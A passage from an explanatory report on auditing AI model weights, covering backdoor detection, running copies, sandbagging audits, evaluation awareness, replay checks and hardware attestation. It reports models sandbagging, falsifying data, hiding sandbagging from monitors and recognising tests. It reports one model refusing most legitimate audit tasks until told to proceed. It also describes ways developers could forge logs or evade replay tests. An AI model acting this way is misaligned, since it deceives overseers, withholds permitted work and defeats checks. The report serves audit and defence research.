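The results for healthy networks were much worse. Of the five that Opus examined, it cleared two without prompting and a third only tentatively, after reaching the time limit. It reported a false flaw in the fourth, and its attempted repair caused 2,018 new errors. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because the most common request will be to confirm that a model is sound.

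Simpler methods also did well. For each broken rule and shifted threshold, a suitable statistic on individual neurons revealed the same flaw, though Nusrat and Nusrat chose the statistics knowing what they had planted. Running all 21 networks from the main test on about 400,000 requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones, but this required having the rules as code. An auditor of a frontier model would have no equivalent of that code, because nobody can write down the correct answer to every possible request.

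All this work used tiny networks. A trillion-parameter model is 500 million times as large as the networks the weight oracle read, and about 200 million times as large as the biggest clinical network, which had 4,801 parameters. Kabra and colleagues expect their way of feeding in weights to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

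The MIT researchers also ran a test much closer to a real audit. They gave GPT-6 Astra two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model, one of which had been trained to agree with its user. GPT-6 Astra could not identify that copy from the weights, according to Nusrat and Nusrat.

AI models' ability to interpret weights is improving quickly. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on creating, editing and analysing small networks, with up to 50 runs of the network per task. It passed 83% of 1,461 cases, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. Nearly all the failures involved learned weights and unfamiliar real data. The newer Astra 6.2 was far more accurate on a sample from GPT-6 Astra's ten worst tasks. An auditor would have to read weights that a developer has trained on real data, so the remaining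 failures matter more for auditing than one would guess from the overall score.

### A proved limit

Better tools may not be able to find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can backdoor certain networks so that no efficient algorithm, even with all the weights and training data, can distinguish them from honestly trained ones appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

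The proof covers two kinds of classifier, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. Training adjusts only the weights after that layer. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers.

- In the first kind, the hidden neurons use the cosine function. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, such as finding a nearly shortest vector in a grid with many dimensions. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem.
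- In the second kind, the neurons use ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. This is the problem of finding a group of points that are all connected to one another, hidden in a large random network.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a weaker result for classifiers of any design, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights of a model with this kind of backdoor may notice a suspicious mechanism, but can't efficiently find an input that triggers it without the secret key. Later researchers built a backdoor with a similar property into transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

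All these guarantees depend on unproved assumptions. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems or for planted clique would remove the corresponding guarantee. An algorithm that was faster than current ones but still not efficient would not invalidate the theorem, though it might make backdoors in small networks detectable in practice. No 2026 advance in complexity theory or cryptography appears to provide an efficient algorithm for either problem.

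The theorem about undetectable backdoors does not carry over directly to language models. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts nearly all its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their backdoors could survive such training. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a frontier model could contain an undetectable backdoor, but there is no proof that it couldn't. The theorem also doesn't imply that typical backdoors are hard to find, and the adapter studies show that some are easy to find.

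Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about backdoors installed by poisoning the training data. It applies when the model learns about the trigger only from labels that mark which examples should set off the bad behaviour. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then learn any trigger rule that the model can. An attacker cannot use this kind of poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

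Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable secret rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both sides did no better than chance.

The result is of limited use to an auditor, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor who had those would already know about the backdoor. An auditor might get such examples after an incident, from logs of the inputs that caused the harm. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the randomness of training, as a dishonest developer could.

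Goldwasser and colleagues suggest preventing the manipulation instead of looking for it afterwards. The client could supply the random numbers for training, or several parties could generate them together. The developer would then prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. An auditor would have to arrange this before training began, and the proof would make training considerably more expensive.

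## Running a copy of the model

An auditor can seldom predict from static analysis how a large model will respond to a particular request, so the auditor has to load the weights and send the request. This leaves the stored file unchanged, as does retraining the copy in memory, provided any new weights are saved to separate files. Making the copy respond as the original did is harder than preserving the file.

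### Rebuilding the conditions

A checkpoint holds the model's weights but not the program that runs them. The auditor needs that program, the tokenizer and chat template, the right number format, the sampling settings and suitable hardware. A mistake in any of these can change the output without producing an error message.

Public software can run most published models, but a frontier developer's architecture may be secret, so the auditor may need the developer's code. Small mistakes in that code are easy to miss. For example, a wrong setting in the part that tracks token order might hardly affect short prompts but make the model incoherent on long ones. The developer could also have written the code to load different weights or treat certain prompts differently, so the auditor should read it and run it on an isolated machine. For a high-assurance audit, a second programmer could write an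 independent version to compare with the developer's.

The tokenizer and template have to be exactly right, including the spaces. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a model called Oak that its makers trained to do badly on hacking challenges when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, its score rose by 13 percentage points. Another model in the paper, Cedar, performed at its best only if the input began with certain reserved tokens that ordinary text never contains. It would never have done so if the tokenizer had treated the names of those tokens as ordinary text. Most models are less sensitive than these two, but a hidden trigger could depend on details like these.

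The number format matters because rounding the weights changes every calculation slightly. It also affects how many GPUs an auditor needs. At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, whereas the 0.6 TB serving copy would fit on eight. Even an auditor who is short of GPUs should run the smaller copy only if it is the version users receive.

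Sampling settings control how the program picks each token. The model gives every possible token a score z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a harmful action over a harmless one. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance falls to about 1 in a million. An auditor who tested at the lower temperature would probably conclude that the model never takes the harmful action, even if users of the real service saw it every day.

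Hardware affects the result because computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. In the bfloat16 format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller. But different GPUs split the sums differently, and the same GPU can split them differently when it handles more requests at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

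The speed of the machine running the model can also affect test scores. Taylor and colleagues left a tic-tac-toe test out of their results for two models because many games timed out, and the scores could differ significantly between machines with different computing resources.

### Testing the rebuild

The best test is to use requests that the original model has already answered. Comparing whole replies does not work well, because sampling is random and one different token changes everything after it. The auditor can instead calculate how likely the rebuilt model was to write each token of the original reply:

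1. Choose a few thousand requests at random from the developer's logs, including long conversations and some that used tools. For each request, the log should give the tokens the model received and wrote, the settings and, if possible, the probability of each token it wrote.
2. Convert the original messages into tokens with the rebuilt template and tokenizer. The result should match the log exactly.
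3. Give the model the logged input and the first part of the logged reply, and calculate the probability of the next logged token. Repeat this for every token in the reply.
4. Compare these probabilities with the logged ones. Small, scattered differences are probably rounding. Large differences, or differences that grow with the length of the conversation, suggest a wrong setting.

Many developers may not have saved the probabilities, but the auditor can still check the rebuild statistically. Suppose the rebuilt model gives a particular token a 10% chance at each of 10,000 places in the logs. If the rebuild is correct, the original model should have written that token 1,000 times, give or take 60. If it wrote the token 1,500 times, something is wrong, and the temperature is a good first thing to check.

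Developers sometimes misconfigure their own tests. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, and on September 22 it revised the model's scores on a set of health questions for this reason. An auditor whose score differs from the developer's should therefore check both tests for errors before suspecting the weights.

A close match with the logs is evidence that the rebuild works. It does not establish that users received this model, because the developer supplied the logs.

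### What the weights allow that an API does not

Outside evaluators usually test frontier models through an API, on the developer's terms. For example, METR (2026) based its pre-release assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on API access and some information from the company, which could also review and edit the published summary. Someone who holds the weights can do several things that this arrangement normally rules out.

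One use of a running copy is to read activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates while it processes a prompt. The usual tool is a linear probe. The auditor runs the model on examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, and records the list of activations h at one layer for each example. A simple program then finds the probe's weights w and constant b for which the score w · h + b best separates the two groups. If a new reply scores high, the model may be representing it internally as dishonest.

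An auditor can also fine-tune the copy. If the model has an ability that it doesn't use in tests, a little training on correct answers may bring it out. Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model, but an auditor with limited hardware can train a small adapter instead.

The auditor can also add random noise to the weights. An ordinary model should get steadily worse as the noise increases, but one that is hiding an ability may improve at first if the noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the ability. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), which reviews ways to detect hidden abilities, credits this method to a 2024 study.

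An auditor who holds the weights can also repeat a test as often as needed, which matters for rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's system card. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would have about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 100 runs, and about a 97% chance in 2,000 runs.

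Finally, running a copy lets the auditor test the model without the developer watching. An API provider receives every prompt, so it could recognise the auditor's methods, change the service during the audit or train the next model to pass. The auditor therefore needs machines that the developer does not monitor. At the developer's own site, that means an isolated room and, ideally, hardware that the auditor has checked.

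### Models that hide what they can do

These methods matter most for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A developer might train a model to sandbag so that it looks less dangerous, but models may also do it without such training. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged in tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

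Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether auditors who hold the weights can catch a sandbagger. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were large models trained to sandbag by imitating a much weaker one, Cedar on many kinds of test and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four people received the weights, tokenizers and test transcripts, and had to identify the sandbaggers.

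In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. They were 95% confident that a model called Yew was sandbagging, but it was a small public model with extra layers that did nothing. The rules barred them from working out which public model each one came from, although a real auditor could do this by comparing weights.

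The auditors had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, neither of which needed access to the weights. Their linear probes had correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they did not trust the probes enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to the double negatives, as the first team had hoped.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test, then measured how much its score on that test improved. The training restored Cedar's full performance, and the auditors identified it. They also cleared one harmless model but now missed Oak, so their total rose only to two out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers trained it on one after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

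Fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because models that aren't sandbagging can improve too. One such model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it. The size of the gain can also be misleading, as when Oak gained 35 points after hiding only 13. These problems matter less in an audit of dangerous abilities, where the auditor mainly wants to know how capable a malicious user could make the model.

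Training on a different test helped only against Cedar's broad sandbagging, and training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either sandbagger. The researchers later tried adding noise inside the models, with ambiguous results. An auditor therefore needs at least one good answer for each type of task, which may be hard to obtain for tasks no human can do well.

The first team trained the models specifically to fool auditors, which made the game unusually hard. But Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging installed with a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals, so the game may have been too easy in that respect. The results also can't provide a reliable detection rate, because the game had only one team of auditors and two sandbaggers, both from the same base model.

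*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) develops methods that alter a model's internal activity, but acknowledges that anyone with the weights can already draw out hidden abilities by fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes work differently from model to model and perform poorly on new kinds of deception.

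Methods that work on the weights are becoming more valuable as reading a model's written reasoning becomes a weaker alternative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra sandbags without being told to.

### How much access helps

The most often cited evidence for deeper access is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective that a team with only API access missed. This supports giving auditors more than API access, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data. An auditor who acquired only a checkpoint would have had more access than the API team but less than the other team.

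Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of access more systematically. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it received and how much of the audited model it had access to. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the activations of more and more hidden layers, starting nearest the output. No level included the weights, though anyone with the weights could compute everything the probes received from the model.

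The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input, and the probe had to spot the substitutions. In the third, the probe had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

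| Task | More access | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cuts the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is large enough | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting substituted answers | Raises the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer at most 0.01 | Going from 100 to 3,000 adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

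A fairness gap is a property of the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs more answers to measure it. A well-chosen substitute answer looks normal, and probes without any internal information did no better than guessing. For detecting lies, more data partly made up for having no access to hidden layers. The AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

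The lie detectors were much less reliable on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 for the kind of lie they had learned from but only 0.67 for other kinds. In one case, where models changed their usual answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, two of the probes did no better than chance. More access sometimes made detection of unfamiliar lies worse, perhaps because the probes learned details that applied only to the original kind of lie. A high score on a published test is therefore not evidence that a probe will catch whatever lies a frontier model might tell.

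The second task also suggests that offline acquisition would prevent a developer from substituting other answers for the model's, because an auditor with a correct copy can calculate the answers independently. The study did not measure this benefit, and the auditor would still have to establish that the copy is the right one.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) provides the best evidence that an auditor can sometimes work without the weights. Liu and Yang trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a type of brain haemorrhage. Some of the networks had learned a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. GPT-6 Astra had to find this relationship using a calculator that gave access either to the network's weights or only to its predictions.

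GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 39 runs where there was something to find, including 12 without the weights. The networks had up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. In another test, the training data under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated their risk. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On a comparison network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in six runs, in a run with the weights.

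Without the calculator, GPT-6 Astra read only the smaller networks reliably. It also declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks until Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable assumptions and complete them. They conclude that computation and good instructions mattered in these audits, but access to the weights did not.

The conclusion is convincing for these networks, which had at most 20 inputs and whose outputs changed smoothly with them. An auditor with unlimited predictions can search such a network thoroughly, but can't try every prompt that a language model might receive, and a backdoor may respond to only one of them. Liu and Yang also point out that testing from outside did worse than reading the weights in Nusrat and Nusrat's study of radiotherapy networks, which allowed a limited number of requests and no calculator. For an auditor of a frontier model, unlimited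 queries may be one of the main benefits of holding a copy.

### A copied model can still recognise a test

A copied model may still behave differently for an auditor, because it may infer from the auditor's prompts that it is being tested. It has no means of detecting that its file was copied, since a stored checkpoint does nothing and a running copy receives only the tokens that the auditor sends it. Offline acquisition keeps the developer's systems from interfering with a test, but it does not make the prompts more realistic.

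Frontier models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on the activations of all six models it examined could separate test prompts from real ones. A model's activations may therefore distinguish tests from real use even when its output doesn't mention the difference.

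Recent models also often mention being evaluated. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

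Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, this review linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot correct for it.

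The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing a model's awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another study, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but it does not prove that the model would behave worse outside the test.

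An auditor with the weights can investigate this directly by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. The auditor averages the activations for test prompts and for real prompts, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. At each step, the program replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. If the model misbehaves more often after this, its awareness of the test was probably improving the original result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a successful example, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests and then used steering to make it act as it did with real users. The method is less certain when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The direction may capture other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their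 length or subject, and strong steering can damage the model's reasoning.

The other approach is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff up to the last step, then let GPT-6 Astra take over from there while another model simulated its tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, far below the rates Apollo saw in its own tests. Severe misbehaviour was 53% less common than with the previous model. The reduction was about 57% after OpenAI removed the cases in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, so such awareness does not seem to explain the improvement. This doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that the models never wrote down.

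An auditor could run the same kind of replay on an acquired copy, but would need the developer's logs and permission to read them. Without a network connection, the auditor would also have to simulate every website and outside service. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges, the model often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior.

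### What the copy leaves out

The weights are only one part of an AI product. Anthropic, for example, sells two products with the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are "the same underlying model", but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. An auditor with a perfect copy of the weights could not tell from them which product they had been used in.

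An earlier version of Fable shows that safeguards outside the main weights can change the answers users receive. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the June 2026 system card announced a safeguard against people using Fable to develop rival frontier models. If a classifier detected such work, the system would quietly make the answers worse by changing the prompt, steering the activations or applying a small fine-tuned addition. An auditor who ran only the main weights would not have seen this. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, after strong criticism. The system then visibly passed flagged requests to another model, Opus 4.8, so the answers to those requests came from different weights.

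A system prompt can also make a large difference. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. An auditor who left out the policy would therefore have greatly overestimated the risk to ordinary users from Sol, but the omission would have mattered much less for Astra.

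To reconstruct the product, the auditor has to collect the other parts separately, as they were on the date in question:

| Part | What it can change | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | Every version in use, with dates |
| Tools | What the model can look up and do | Definitions, permissions and samples of real responses |
| Classifiers | Which requests and replies the system blocks or diverts | Their weights, thresholds and the action each one triggers |
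| Retrieval stores | The documents that the system adds to a prompt | A snapshot of the documents and the search settings |
| Memory | What the system tells the model about a user | The rules for saving and using notes, with test accounts in place of real users |
| Routing | Which model answers | The routing rules and the weights of every model they can select |
| Adapters and steering vectors | Behaviour on selected requests | The files and the conditions that activate them |

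Some of these parts change daily, and several may belong to other companies. An auditor who wants to know what users experience may find it easier to test the live service and use the copy to explain surprising results.

For other questions, the bare model is the right thing to test. OpenAI runs many of its own safety tests without the safeguards it uses in production, so an auditor could try to repeat them on a copy. The bare model is also what a thief would get, so running it, with fine-tuning to draw out anything hidden, is the most direct way to find out what the thief could do.

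## Connecting the stored weights to the model in use and to its training

A perfect forensic copy shows what was in storage when the auditor read it. It doesn't show how the developer produced the weights or which weights the servers used to respond to users, since the servers might have loaded a different file.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "model version attestation" for the missing link to users. They define it as a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and whatever produced it, including the model version, its configuration, the documents available for retrieval and the serving setup. For a disputed reply, it would establish which weights, system prompt and documents produced the text, and when. The version name that a service reports with its replies is not enough, because the developer can put any name there. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat attestation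 as an open problem. They think the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules point towards the need for it, but the Act does not define it.

An auditor can try to connect the stored weights to the model in use by reading the weights from a running server's memory, by checking whether the acquired copy would have given the same replies as the model in use, or by having the hardware sign a statement of what it loaded.

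### Reading the weights from a running server

The most direct evidence of which weights a server is using is in the memory of its AI chips. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering this evidence "largely aspirational" with current tools, but researchers have recovered it from small systems.

Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, built a tool called AiP for this purpose. The main difficulty is that a GPU holds the weights as long runs of numbers with no labels, while the descriptions of those numbers are in the host computer's main memory. AiP therefore starts from a snapshot of each:

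1. It finds the Python program in main memory and searches the objects that Python is keeping track of until it finds the one that represents the model.
2. From that object, it works out the name and shape of each layer's tensors and finds the addresses of their values. It discards leftover tensors that have the wrong shape or invalid addresses.
3. It copies the values from the GPU snapshot and loads them into an empty model with the same structure.

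Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five kinds of network in each of six versions of the TensorFlow and PyTorch frameworks. AiP recovered every weight of all 30 models, and each recovered model was exactly as accurate as the original. The largest model had 94.6 million weights. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours.

Memory snapshots are particularly useful for models that keep learning after release. In one test, the researchers took a snapshot every five minutes while two models trained continuously, and partway through they began adding poisoned data to create a backdoor. In the copies recovered from snapshots taken from that point on, the backdoor worked about 98% of the time in one model and always in the other. A copy stored on the day of release would not have contained the backdoor.

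A model with custom layers needs the developer's code as well as its weights to run. In February 2026, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, in *Achieving Zen*, presented ZEN, a tool that also recovers this code from memory. ZEN compares the unknown model with a library of known ones, picks the closest, and patches that model's code to match what was in memory. It identified the right base model and produced a working copy for all 21 models tested. The largest was Llama 3, with 8.0 billion weights on a single GPU. The evidence is weaker for the Llama models, because the researchers judged those copies by reading their output on 100 text samples.

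A trillion-parameter model is 125 times as large and would be spread over dozens of GPUs in several servers, so the auditor would need snapshots from all of them. ZEN also assumes a Python-based system, a common framework, a base model in its library and unencrypted memory that nobody has tampered with. Assuming no tampering is a serious limitation for an audit, because the researchers captured main memory with LiME, which runs inside the kernel of the machine being examined, and a rootkit there could falsify the snapshot.

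The search is easier for an auditor who has an acquired copy than it is with either tool, because the auditor knows which numbers to look for. Thirty-two consecutive 2-byte weights make a 64-byte pattern that is very unlikely to occur by chance. The auditor could search the GPU snapshots for a few such patterns from every tensor. The serving program may have rounded or rearranged the weights, so the patterns should come from the serving copy, in the program's layout. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on a large deployment.

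Even a complete match shows only what the inspected servers held in memory at one moment. With enough warning, a developer could load the approved weights just before the snapshot, or keep them in memory unused while another model answered requests. The auditor also has to take the snapshots before shutting anything down for offline acquisition.

### Replaying requests on the acquired copy

Replaying logged requests covers a longer period. As when testing a rebuilt copy, the auditor gives the model a logged request and reply and checks whether the model could have written that reply. This takes less computing time than generating a new reply, because the model can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel. *DiFR* (2025), which develops such a check, reports processing three to five times as many tokens per second.

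Even the right model will not reproduce its calculations exactly on other hardware, because of the rounding differences described in the previous section. The auditor therefore needs a test that tolerates small differences but still detects a different model.

One of the two tests in *DiFR* uses the random numbers behind each reply. The service picks tokens using a random number generator, and the auditor knows its starting value, or seed. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the service picks "yes" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If rounding on the auditor's machine changes the 60% to 60.1%, the two machines disagree only when the random number falls between 0.600 and 0.601, which happens on average once in 1,000 tokens. A different model that gave "yes" a probability of 50% would disagree 100 times in 1,000. A single mismatch could therefore come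 from rounding, but the number of mismatches in a long reply can be strong evidence of whether the service used the expected model.

The other test in *DiFR* compares activations, which the service saves in compressed form as it writes the reply. *TOPLOC* (2025) also tests for small numerical differences. A computer stores most numbers as an exponent, which gives the approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives the digits. *TOPLOC* counts the exponents that differ between the original run and the rerun, and measures how far apart the mantissas are. Such a test works if every honest rerun differs less from the original run than any dishonest one does.

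*TOPLOC* reports that its method can distinguish between models, between prompts and between number formats. The researchers used four models, including the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They also secretly altered the prompt, for example by telling the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid talking about poverty, or always praise tacos. Detecting such hidden instructions would be valuable in an audit. But telling four public models apart is easier than telling a model from a lightly fine-tuned copy, which is the substitution an auditor should worry about most.

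Tolerating small numerical differences between machines can also let a cheat alter a model's output undetected. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would alter its output. In the bfloat16 format, many of these changes were no larger than the ordinary differences between machines, so no threshold could separate the two. The 32-bit format reduced the ordinary differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, enough to tell them apart. Jin and colleagues therefore regard 32 bits as the minimum for checking replies, but developers usually serve large models in 16 bits or fewer. Jin and colleagues add that a cheat would rarely have time to calculate such a change while a user waits.

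Both kinds of test require the developer to save seeds or activations as it serves users. If the logs contain only text, the auditor has to rely on how probable each token was, which is weaker evidence for any one reply.

A more basic problem is that a developer could forge the log by serving one model, then running the approved model on the same requests and logging its replies instead. The forged log would pass every replay test. To detect this, the auditor needs copies of the replies from someone else, such as the users who received them. Alternatively, the developer could send each user a signed hash of the request and reply along with the reply itself, and the user could later compare the hash with the log.

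### How many requests to replay

Suppose a developer answered a fraction f of all requests with a different model, and an auditor replays 1,000 requests chosen at random. If the replay test detects every substituted reply, the formula for spot-checking storage fragments gives the chance of catching at least one:

1 − (1 − f)^1000

This chance is 63.2% if f is 0.1%, and 99.996% if f is 1%. To have a 95% chance of catching substitution at a rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need to replay about 3,000 requests.

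If the test detects only a share d of the substituted replies, f × d replaces f in the formula. Gaps in the log can do more damage, because the auditor can sample only what the developer kept:

| Situation | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the test detects every substituted reply | 63.2% | 99.996% |
| Complete log, and the test detects half of them | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| The developer removed 90% of the substituted replies from the log, and the test detects the rest | 9.5% | 63.6% |
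| The developer removed all of them | 0% | 0% |

A larger sample can make up for a weak test, but not for a log from which the developer has removed every substituted reply. The auditor can check the log by sending requests from ordinary-looking accounts, keeping the replies and looking for them in the log later. If the developer substitutes replies at random and hides every substitution, each request has a chance f of being missing from the log, so 1,000 requests give the same chances of detection as before, 63.2% and 99.996%. This works only if the developer can't recognise the auditor's accounts.

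If the test wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000, an auditor who replays 1,000 requests should expect one flag even when the developer is honest, so a single flag is no evidence of cheating. An honest developer would have less than a 0.1% chance of producing six or more flags, so that many would be evidence.

The formula also assumes that the auditor cares equally about all requests. If a developer served a different model to only one customer, who sent 0.001% of all requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of including any from that customer. An auditor who suspects this should sample each important customer separately.

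### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, the auditor relies on a processor's signature instead of the developer's records. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Cloud companies sell this protection as confidential computing. An attestation of model weights could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a private key and certifies the matching public key.
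2. The processor hashes the serving program as it loads it into the protected area. The program then hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. As in the TPM check of the boot disc, the auditor sends a new random number. The processor signs this number together with the two hashes and a public key that the program has just created.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the program's hash against a version whose source code the auditor has read, and the weights' hash against the acquired serving copy.
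5. The program signs each reply with the private key that matches its new public key, which links the reply to the weights.

If the program also signed the time, the system prompt and any retrieved documents, the result would be close to model version attestation as Dehghantanha and Homayoun define it.

The main weakness is that the developer physically possesses the processors. Shavit writes that hardware security experts generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. An attacker who extracted the private key could sign a false statement about any weights. Shavit adds that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so inspectors could examine a random sample of chips, ideally in tamper-evident packaging. The auditor must also trust the manufacturer.

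The serving program is another weak point. If it can replace the weights after hashing them, or load an adapter that it does not hash, the signature will be genuine but misleading. A developer could also run attested servers alongside ordinary ones, so attestation covers all users only if their software rejects replies without a valid signature.

How much protection slows training depends on the hardware. Jin and colleagues found that training a small image model entirely inside a protected processor took 31 times as long as normal, and larger language models did not fit in its memory. Protected GPUs are starting to appear, but Jin and colleagues describe support across different kinds of AI chip as inconsistent.

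Attestation can also interfere with memory forensics, because AiP and ZEN require a readable copy of memory and trusted execution environments are designed to prevent such copying. An auditor who wants both would need the protected program itself to provide samples of the weights.

### Linking the weights to their training

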